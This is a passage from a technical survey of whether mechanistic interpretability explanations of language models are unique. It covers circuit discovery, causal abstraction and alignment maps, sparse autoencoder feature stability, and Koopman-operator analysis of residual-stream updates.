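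The counting condition is also hard to satisfy. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 13 edges each, so it has 156 edges and $2^{156}$ possible circuits. With 1,000 prompts and only two distinguishable outputs per prompt, there are already $2^{1000}$ possible combinations of outputs, far more than the number of circuits. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem.

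### Different edges, same computation?

Two circuits with different edges may each capture part of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare words, and some edges appeared only in the circuits for words in one frequency range.

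The differences had little to do with word frequency. Makou and colleagues started from the edges that appeared for every frequency range and added those found for only one. The added edges kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on words from the other ranges. Only 1% to 2% of the edges found for only one range appeared in all three repeated searches. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

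Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two behaviors relied on different components, and the method correctly found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

These results are good evidence that the Pythia models copy common and rare words in the same way, but weaker evidence that the models have only one route for doing so. In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are separate routes that both work for every input, so a circuit found on small values of $x$ would transfer perfectly to large ones even though a second route exists. ACDC also had no penalty for reusing edges it had already found. When Chen and colleagues removed their penalty for reusing edges, two GPT-2 circuits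 for the name task overlapped by 18.5% instead of 4.1%. A common core could therefore reflect a bias in the search method as well as what the model needs for the task.

Some of the variety among circuits may come from treating several tasks as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides standard tasks into variants, for example by sentence structure or the position of the relevant item. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their edges, but those for the first and eighth positions shared only 41%.

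The same issue affects Chen and colleagues' three-edge chain, which looked indispensable only when one circuit had to handle the whole name task. When they removed all three edges from circuits they had already found for that task, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they instead prohibited the edges during a new search, they could not find a circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split the prompts by which of the two names came first and searched for a circuit for each group, they found sparse circuits that worked well for both groups without any of the three edges.

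## Does matching interventions single out one algorithm?

Two algorithms that give the same answer on every input can still imply different results when someone changes a value inside the network. Causal abstraction uses these differences to decide which algorithm a network implements. It pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network and requires that changing either one have the same effect on the answer.

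### Interchange interventions on a small network

Take four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 0 or 1. The task is to say whether the statements "$a=b$" and "$c=d$" are both true or both false. One algorithm computes the truth value $B_1$ of "$a=b$" and the truth value $B_2$ of "$c=d$", and answers "yes" when they agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give weights for a ReLU network that implements it. A simplified version is

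$$h_1=\max\{0,a-b\},\quad h_2=\max\{0,b-a\},\quad h_3=\max\{0,c-d\},\quad h_4=\max\{0,d-c\},$$

$$y=|h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4|,$$

with the answer "yes" when $y$ is below one half.

Another algorithm pairs the inputs differently. It computes the truth values $C_1$ of "$a=c$" and $C_2$ of "$b=d$", and outputs "yes" when they agree. Both algorithms output "yes" exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1, so they give the same output on every input.

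An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. We run the network on a base input, $(1,1,0,1)$, for which the answer is "no". We then replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from a source input, $(1,0,0,0)$. Now $y=|1+0-0-1|=0$, so the answer becomes "yes". This is the right result if $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry $B_1$, because $B_1$ is false in the source and $B_2$ is false in the base. If they carried $C_1$, the answer should have stayed "no", because $C_1$ is false in both inputs.

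Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs on which the patched network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With 16 inputs there are 256 pairs. The first algorithm predicts the patched network's answer correctly on all 256, and the rival does so on 128.

The rival algorithm would still fail if $C_1$ were placed elsewhere in the same layer. The inputs $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$ both set all four hidden units to zero, so patching from either has the same effect, but $C_1$ is true for one and false for the other. Requiring interventions to match therefore rules out this algorithm, even though its outputs match the network's.

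The test covers only hidden values that some input produces. If the experimenter sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1, a combination no input produces, the rule "$B_1$ is true when $h_1=h_2$" stops working. With $c=d$, the algorithm then predicts "yes", but $y=2$ and the network's answer is "no". *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) accordingly treats a match under interchange interventions as a weaker relation than a match under every intervention on the paired parts.

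### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons. Suppose a layer stores two quantities $p$ and $q$ as $(p+q,\;p-q)$. Swapping either neuron's value between runs changes both $p$ and $q$, but swapping the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes only $p$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger developed with other colleagues, learns such directions. The researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions. The patched state is

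$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}),$$

where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Gradient descent adjusts $P$, with the network's weights frozen, until the patched outputs follow the algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that she held back from training.

Searching for directions enlarges the set of candidate explanations. Even without such a search, Méloux and colleagues found many perfect mappings within individual small networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates the question of whether a network and an algorithm agree under corresponding interventions from the question of where each variable is in the network. Agreement alone does not determine the location, so a researcher also needs an alignment that assigns each variable its own block of coordinates.

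### The theorem about unrestricted maps

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to expose a variable, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. The alignment map $\phi$ could be any one-to-one function from hidden states to new coordinates. An experimenter would apply $\phi$, swap some of the new coordinates, and map back to hidden states with $\phi^{-1}$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. For any network and any algorithm for the task it solves, some map gives a perfect match under all interchange interventions, provided that:

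- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for some hidden state, whether or not any input produces that state;
- the network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network answers every input correctly.

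The second condition holds with probability one for a randomly initialised transformer, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though Sutter and colleagues argue that it usually holds in practice.

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. We number the hidden states that inputs can produce, and $\phi$ sends state $k$ to the coordinates $(k,k)$. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read the value of any variable from it. The first coordinate stands for the variable under test. Copying it from a run on input 2 into a run on input 1 gives $(2,1)$, which no input produces. The algorithm predicts some answer for this combination, and we can define $\phi^{-1}$ to send $(2,1)$ to any unused hidden state for which the network gives that answer. There are always enough such states. If an answer scores strictly highest at one hidden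 state, then by continuity it scores highest throughout a small region around that state. The region contains uncountably many states, and there are only countably many combinations.

The map, rather than the network, has carried out the algorithm. The four-input network avoided this problem only because different inputs shared a hidden state. If we add a fifth hidden neuron that stores $a+2b+4c+8d$ and has no outgoing connections, the network computes its answers exactly as before. But each input now has its own hidden state, so an unrestricted map can match the rival algorithm perfectly.

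In identifiability terms, the unknown is an algorithm together with its map, and the data are the network's answers under interchange interventions. The class of allowed maps is so large that every algorithm for the task fits these data perfectly. The algorithms therefore lie in the same fibre, and testing more pairs cannot rule any of them out. Excitation theorems avoid this problem by fixing the nodes before the experiment. Here each map defines its own interventions, so two rival accounts can both pass without predicting different results for the same physical change to the network.

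### Aligning untrained networks

Gradient descent may not find a map even if one exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible neural network in place of the rotation in DAS. One task was the equality problem above, with vectors of four numbers in place of bits. In a trained MLP, these non-linear maps matched the two-equality algorithm almost perfectly at every layer. Rotations matched it much less well at the third layer than at earlier layers, which, taken alone, might suggest that the network had finished using those variables by then. On an MLP with random weights, the most complex non-linear map still reached an IIA above 80%.

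They also used the name task studied in GPT-2 small, with an algorithm whose single variable records which of the two names the sentence repeats. Among Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task, yet the non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including those before the model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that already solves the task.

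In practice, a map can only learn a lookup table of limited size. A third algorithm for the equality problem copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, and its IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. The map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but could not fit 1.28 million. A test with a limited map can therefore reject an algorithm, but this may only be because the map lacks capacity.

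### Smaller classes of maps and harder tests

One reply is to test whether a map generalises. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still gave a perfect match with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a rotation. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names. This test distinguishes a network that has learned the task from one that has not, but maps for two different algorithms could both generalise in the same trained network.

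Restricting the maps to rotations can separate algorithms too. Sutter and colleagues trained MLPs to follow one of two known algorithms for the same logical task, corresponding to the two sides of

$$(A\wedge B)\vee(B\wedge C)=B\wedge(A\vee C).$$

At the layer where the experimenters had trained the network to hold the variables, a rotation matched the correct algorithm perfectly. Its match with the wrong algorithm was about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. Non-linear maps matched both algorithms almost equally well. This is good evidence that restricting the maps to a small class can restore uniqueness, at least between two candidates, when the variables are encoded in the assumed way, as the experimenters had arranged in these networks.

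Nobody knows in advance how a language model encodes its variables. Researchers who allow only a narrow class of mappings may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and those who allow a wide class may find variables that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. Philosophers met a similar problem when they first tried to say what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that early definitions required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and that many came to think this was too easy to satisfy after a series of "triviality arguments". They argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied together with questions about generalisation and prediction.

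### The dispute over dormant pathways

Rotations can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues gave a three-neuron example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The network copies its input $x$ to $h_1$ and $h_3$, leaves $h_2$ at zero, and outputs $y=2h_2+h_3$. So $h_3$ carries the signal, $h_1$ is disconnected from the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output only if it were nonzero.

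Patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$, turns the difference of 4 in $h_1$ into an increase of 2 in both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden state is then $(3,2,1)$ and the output is 5, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. The output changes because the patch moves information from the disconnected neuron $h_1$ into the dormant pathway through $h_2$. A researcher could conclude that the direction carries the network's signal, although it does not include $h_3$.

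Makelov and colleagues proposed removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. In the example, this leaves only $h_2$, which is zero in both runs, so the effect vanishes. An effect that remains is evidence against an illusion. They also suggested comparing how much the two parts of the direction vary across ordinary inputs, since a dormant part should hardly vary.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction can be faithful even if part of it has no effect downstream. (Geiger co-wrote both papers.) Suppose an early layer writes $x$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a later layer reads only $h_2$. The network stores $x$ along the diagonal direction, even though the $h_1$ component has no effect downstream. Patching along this direction produces exactly the state that the other input would have produced. Wu and colleagues also argued that whether a direction counts as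 faithful depends on how one evaluates the patch and what one means by a cause.

Their objection is a reason not to treat every disconnected component as a warning sign, but it does not make the three-neuron patch a good description of normal operation, because the patch sets $h_2$ to 2 and $h_2$ is zero on every input.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A patch can be spurious even without a dormant pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe maps that join a direction separating the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They constructed a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". The language model Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but it represents both gender and number.

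A simplified case shows how a linear map can link gender to verb number. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and another makes the verb plural when it is positive. Every subject is singular, so this second coordinate starts at −3. An invertible linear map can read along one direction and write along another, so it could add 2 to the number coordinate for each unit of change in gender. Patching from "woman" into "man" then raises the number coordinate from −3 to 1, and the verb becomes plural. A rotation has to write along the direction it reads, so here it could raise the number coordinate by at most 1, and the verb would stay singular.

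Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, and each is tightly enough clustered, relative to the distance the patch has to cover. Rotations also work under stricter conditions. In practice, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates was enough to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B.

A case in which the algorithm was plausible is more worrying. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it computes whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly larger class of maps found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to control it. Removing that subspace left accuracy at 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not need the subspace, but it is not conclusive, because other parts of the model could have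 compensated for the loss. The model may still compute a carry somewhere else, or encode it non-linearly.

The geometry of the subspace also differed between a genuine case of number agreement and the spurious cases. In the genuine case, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the spurious cases, the inputs separated along one direction and the outputs changed along a perpendicular one. A high IIA would not reveal this difference.

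### Why a part can outperform the whole

The training objective can also favour misleading directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines cases where patching a learned direction changes the output more than patching the entire hidden state that contains it. One published sentiment direction scored 109.8%, where patching the whole state scored 100%.

When a change is small, the effects of its perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the states of two runs differ by $(3,-2)$ and the output rises by one for each unit in either coordinate. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only the first coordinate raises it by 3, because this leaves out the change in the second coordinate, which lowers the output by 2. The larger effect does not show that the first coordinate represents the variable more cleanly.

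The usual DAS objective rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced this objective with one that targets the effect of the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared at the last state before the output in fourteen models. So if repeated runs of DAS agree on a direction, the agreement may come partly from their shared objective. Patching the whole state is a useful check because it involves no training.

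### Interpretations with the same implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva study when interpretations are equivalent, without requiring anyone to name the algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An interpretation could then be unique up to equivalence, much as the weights of a tanh network are unique up to the order and signs of its neurons.

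Nobody can list every implementation, so the procedure samples some. For each of two networks, it alters components outside the known circuit to create a variant that should have the same interpretation. It then checks whether the variant's internal representations are closer to those of the original network or to those of the other one, where "close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if variants are closer to their originals about half the time, and 0 if they always are.

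Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised four algorithms that sort the list and two that count its entries, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the name task, it was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

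Their theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions for approximate equivalence in terms of how similar the representations are. The theorems apply only when both interpretations come from the same circuit and describe it at a chosen level of abstraction, so they cannot be used to choose between the circuits through $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the two-unit network from earlier. The sampling procedure also needs a circuit to begin with, because the circuit determines which components can be altered. If a network contains two sufficient circuits, the variants will depend on which one the researcher found.

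The definition also depends on what counts as an implementation. If we allowed arbitrary alignment maps, any network that solved the task and met the other conditions of the theorem about unrestricted maps would implement every algorithm for that task. Sorting and counting would then have the same implementations among these networks, so we could not use the definition to distinguish them.

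## Are the features in a circuit properties of the network?

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm the researcher already has in mind, whereas many recent circuits are built from features that a second program has learned from the network's activations. Single neurons often make poor nodes for a circuit because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Learned features are usually easier to interpret, but if several sets of features fit the activations equally well, a circuit built from them will be ambiguous too.

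### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for learning features is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, turns it into a longer list $z$ of mostly zeros, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b.$$

Each column of the dictionary $D$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. The dictionary usually has many more columns than $x$ has coordinates. Training makes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ small while keeping $z$ sparse. One common version penalises the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty), while the TopK version keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

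### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Without a sparsity requirement, the equation $x=Dz$ determines neither $D$ nor $z$, because $DT^{-1}$ and $Tz$ fit just as well for any invertible $T$. But $Tz$ is usually not sparse, so requiring sparsity can rule it out.

Suppose first that we know the dictionary $D$, and that two codes, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, give the same $x$. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $D$ maps it to zero. If every set of $2k$ columns of $D$ is linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

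Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein extended this to an unknown dictionary in 2006. The data determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the condition on $2k$ columns holds, every set of $k$ features has at least $k+1$ examples, and these examples have no coincidental linear dependencies. The data must also be exact sparse combinations of the features, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates its input.

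The requirement about coincidences matters in an example from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). A network represents objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. One dictionary has six features, such as "blue" and "square", and uses two for each object. Another has nine, such as "blue square", and uses one. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors $b$ and $s$, and every blue square is exactly $b+s$. The first dictionary then needs strengths that sum to 2 to represent a blue square, while the second needs its unit vector $(b+s)/\sqrt2$ at a strength of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Both dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly, but a sparsity criterion selects the combined features. If blueness and squareness varied independently, some objects would be $2b+s$, which is not a multiple of $b+s$,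 so one combined feature would not be enough.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes statistical independence instead of sparsity. It models the data as $x=As$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and the entries of $s$ are independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the distribution of $x$ determines $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns, as long as at most one entry of $s$ is Gaussian. If two entries are Gaussian with equal variance, any rotation of them gives another pair of independent Gaussians, so the original pair cannot be identified from the data. If two entries are each $1$ or $-1$ at random, rotating them by 45 degrees produces the points $(\pm\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$. The new coordinates are not independent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. This form of ICA allows no more components than $x$ has coordinates, whereas most sparse autoencoders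 are designed to find far more.

### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training finds the same dictionary twice. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. The researchers then paired the features of the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and once using the columns of $D$. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

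By this measure, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Not all of the unmatched features were noise. For example, one autoencoder had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature matched to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

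Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had any feature direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

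Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensated for the unstable features being active less often. Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, where most of the stable features disappeared. Automatically generated explanations did not reliably distinguish the two networks. Features from the random network could also receive plausible explanations with high scores, so a readable feature is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

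Training with different seeds can produce different dictionaries when several fit equally well, and more data could not help in that case. It can also happen when one dictionary is best but training gets stuck before reaching it, which a better training method could fix. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss function. They add that the sudden switching in TopK may make this worse, since autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds.

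Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that some of the ambiguity lies in the dictionary. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspace they spanned did. To test how this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but their features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. These data violate the classical condition, which requires any 16 features to be linearly independent, because any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

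GPT-2 is a much less extreme case. Its roughly 1,600 unstable features have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they mainly occupy) of about 450 to 500 out of 768. With $k=64$, the classical condition requires any 128 features to be independent, and 1,600 features could easily satisfy this in that many dimensions. The plane is a proven source of instability, but it may therefore not explain most of the instability in GPT-2.

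### Different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries approach a "canonical" set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be divided further). They compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

To test completeness, they moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had no similar feature. Other features duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had, so adding them made the reconstruction worse, and they had to replace existing features instead.

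Researchers tested whether features were atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large autoencoder. The second autoencoder described each direction as a combination of about four directions from a new set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts such as science, fame, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the correct original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. This is good evidence that many features have recognisable parts, but not that the parts fully account for the features.

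A circuit drawn with a larger dictionary might have one node for Einstein where a circuit drawn with a smaller one has several. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which makes that choice part of the explanation.

### Reproducible features and true features

Every seed could produce the same nine colour-and-shape features even if the six simpler ones better described how the data arose. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data.

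Nelson and colleagues use "structural" differently from control engineers, whose meaning is closer to what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. Agreement between seeds is evidence only for statistical identifiability.

Because exact agreement is unlikely in practice, their definition allows an error $\varepsilon$. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the functions from inputs to representations in two optimal runs. The representation is nearly identifiable if some allowed transformation $h$ satisfies

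$$\|f-h\circ f'\|\le\varepsilon$$

for every such pair. Nelson and colleagues proved that if training determines a network's outputs, it also nearly determines the representation at an earlier layer, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. The error depends on how much the remaining layers stretch or shrink distances. If they change small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, then $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. A distortion of 1% gives a factor of 0.14, and one of 10% gives 0.46, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The researchers acknowledge that the distortion is difficult to test in a real network.

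ICA can then determine the remaining rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. Concluding that these coordinates are the true factors behind the data also requires an assumption about how the data arose.

### Final-layer representations

At the last layer, a simpler argument gives an exact result. Let $\gamma(x)$ be the final hidden state of a model on input $x$, and let $\Lambda$ be the matrix that turns it into logits. Suppose that a second model with hidden states $\gamma_*(x)$ and matrix $\Lambda_*$ gives the same logits on every input:

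$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x)=\Lambda\gamma(x).$$

If the hidden states have $d$ coordinates and $\Lambda_*$ has rank $d$, there is a matrix $P$ with $P\Lambda_*=I$. Multiplying by $P$ gives $\gamma_*(x)=P\Lambda\gamma(x)$, so the same linear map converts the first model's hidden state into the second's on every input. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that this map is unique and invertible if $\Lambda$ also has rank $d$ and the first model's hidden states span the whole space. If the models add biases to their logits, the map can also include a shift, making it affine.

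A sparse description of one model's final layer can therefore be converted into a sparse description of the other's. If $\gamma(x)=Dz$ and $\gamma_*(x)=A\gamma(x)+b$, then $\gamma_*(x)=(AD)z+b$, so the same features are active on the same inputs. However, $A$ can change the angles between features and the size of reconstruction errors in different directions, so two autoencoders trained to minimise squared error might still learn different features.

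The exact result covers only the final layer and requires identical logits. Lee and Kondor also proved a version for nearly identical logits, with an error that depends on the readout matrix. Having similar predicted probabilities can be a weaker condition than having similar logits. Nelson and colleagues describe earlier work that found two models can have nearly the same next-token probabilities, as measured by a standard statistical distance, and still have different final-layer representations.

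### Treating depth as time

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a unique quantity in the way a layer changes the residual stream, instead of in the features at one layer. They fix one token position and treat depth as time:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+u_\ell+m(x_\ell+u_\ell).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream vector before layer $\ell$, $u_\ell$ is what attention adds to it, and $m$ is the MLP block together with its normalisation. The whole update, denoted $F$, has the form of a control system with inputs $u_\ell$.

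The update is nonlinear, but the Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ gives an equivalent linear description. It acts on observables, which are numbers that one can compute from the state, and sends each observable $\psi$ to its value after the update:

$$(\mathcal K\psi)(x,u)=\psi(F(x,u)).$$

This is linear in $\psi$ even if $F$ is nonlinear in $x$, because the updated value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their updated values. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many observables.

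Sometimes a few are enough. Take a system without inputs, in which

$$x_1\to0.5x_1,\qquad x_2\to0.8x_2+x_1^2.$$

The observables $x_1$ and $x_2$ are not enough for a linear description, because the second update needs $x_1^2$. If we add $x_1^2$ as a third observable, it updates to $0.25x_1^2$, and the list is complete:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_1^2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0\\0&0.8&1\\0&0&0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

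The invariance condition requires the update to turn every observable in the dictionary into a linear combination of observables in the same dictionary. The matrix $A$ in this example has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, and each is the factor by which some combination of observables shrinks at every step.

Replacing the observables with invertible linear combinations of themselves turns $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$, which is the engineer's similarity transformation. The eigenvalues stay the same, because if $Av=\lambda v$, then $(TAT^{-1})(Tv)=\lambda Tv$. This requires the same change of coordinates before and after the layer. Doubling the value of every observable only after the layer would double all the eigenvalues. The skip connection in the residual stream carries each coordinate forward unchanged, which is a reason to use the same coordinates at both points.

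The eigenvalues depend on which observables the dictionary can express. A dictionary with only $x_1$ also satisfies the invariance condition, and its only eigenvalue is 0.5. Adding $x_1^3$ to the full list produces another eigenvalue, 0.125. Dhor and Chen sometimes describe the eigenvalues as a property of the model, but under their theorem the eigenvalues are a property of the layer's update together with the space of observables. A researcher who wants to compare two models therefore also has to justify the choice of observables.

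### The predicted and measured error rates

Dhor and Chen estimate the eigenvalues from recorded activations. For $M$ samples of a stream vector, an attention write and the next stream vector, they fit

$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1})\approx A\Psi(x_\ell)+Bu_\ell$$

by least squares, where $\Psi$ is the list of $N$ observables. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in any eigenvalue after the best matching is at most

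$$C\sqrt{\frac{N+\log(1/\delta)}{M}}.$$

The error should therefore fall as $M^{-1/2}$, so ten times as much data makes it about 3.2 times smaller. Dhor and Chen also proved that no estimator can improve on this rate in general. Besides invariance, the theorem assumes that the attention writes vary in every direction (persistent excitation), that they are uncorrelated with the observables, and that extreme values are rare. The constant $C$ grows when the eigenvectors of $A$ are nearly parallel, because a small error in the matrix can then cause a large error in its eigenvalues.

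Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a real transformer, so the researchers split their data into two halves, fitted each half and measured how far apart the eigenvalues were. They used 32 observables, built either from the leading directions of the activations and random waves (the "spectral" dictionary) or from random directions. The table gives the exponent with which the largest difference between the halves scaled with the amount of data.

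| Model | Spectral dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 ± 0.007 | −0.290 ± 0.011 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 ± 0.024 | −0.240 ± 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 ± 0.031 | −0.406 ± 0.030 |
| Prediction | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the spectral dictionary on Qwen3-8B-Base matched the prediction, and only for the largest difference. The median difference fell with an exponent of −0.338 and the mean with −0.375, so most eigenvalues converged more slowly. For GPT-2 small, the exponent was −0.286, so ten times as much data reduced the difference by a factor of only 1.9.

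Dhor and Chen ruled out extreme values and correlations within documents as the main reasons for the slow convergence. They suggest that most of the fits had too little data to reach the predicted rate. Exponents moved towards −0.5 as the sample size grew relative to the theoretical requirement, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). The sample for GPT-2's random dictionary was three times the estimated requirement, but the exponent was still −0.290.

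Even a perfect match would be limited evidence for the theory, because least-squares estimates usually converge at this rate whether or not the fitted equation is correct. If the dictionary isn't exactly invariant, estimates from two halves of the data can converge to the same eigenvalues even though the Koopman operator does not have them. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that this bias does not shrink with more data. In their main experiments, the relative error of the fitted equation was 15% to 30% with the spectral dictionary, so its observables were only roughly invariant.

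### Are the attention writes really external?

The attention writes $u_\ell$ depend on the state $x_\ell$, whereas an engineer chooses the injections into a compartmental model. With a causal mask, the streams at earlier positions do not depend on the current token, but the current token's own stream supplies the query and can also be attended to. Patching $x_\ell$ therefore changes $u_\ell$ too, and a prediction that holds $u_\ell$ fixed omits the patch's effect through attention.

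Dhor and Chen found that the strongest correlation between a combination of the observables and a combination of the attention writes was 0.82 in GPT-2 small and about 0.95 in the other two models. Overall, the observables explained only 8% to 22% of the variation in the writes, so the dependence was concentrated in a few directions. When Dhor and Chen removed the predictable part of the writes and refitted, the eigenvalues moved 5 to 9 times as much as they typically differed between two halves of the data. The two conventions therefore give different answers, and the paper leaves open which is right.

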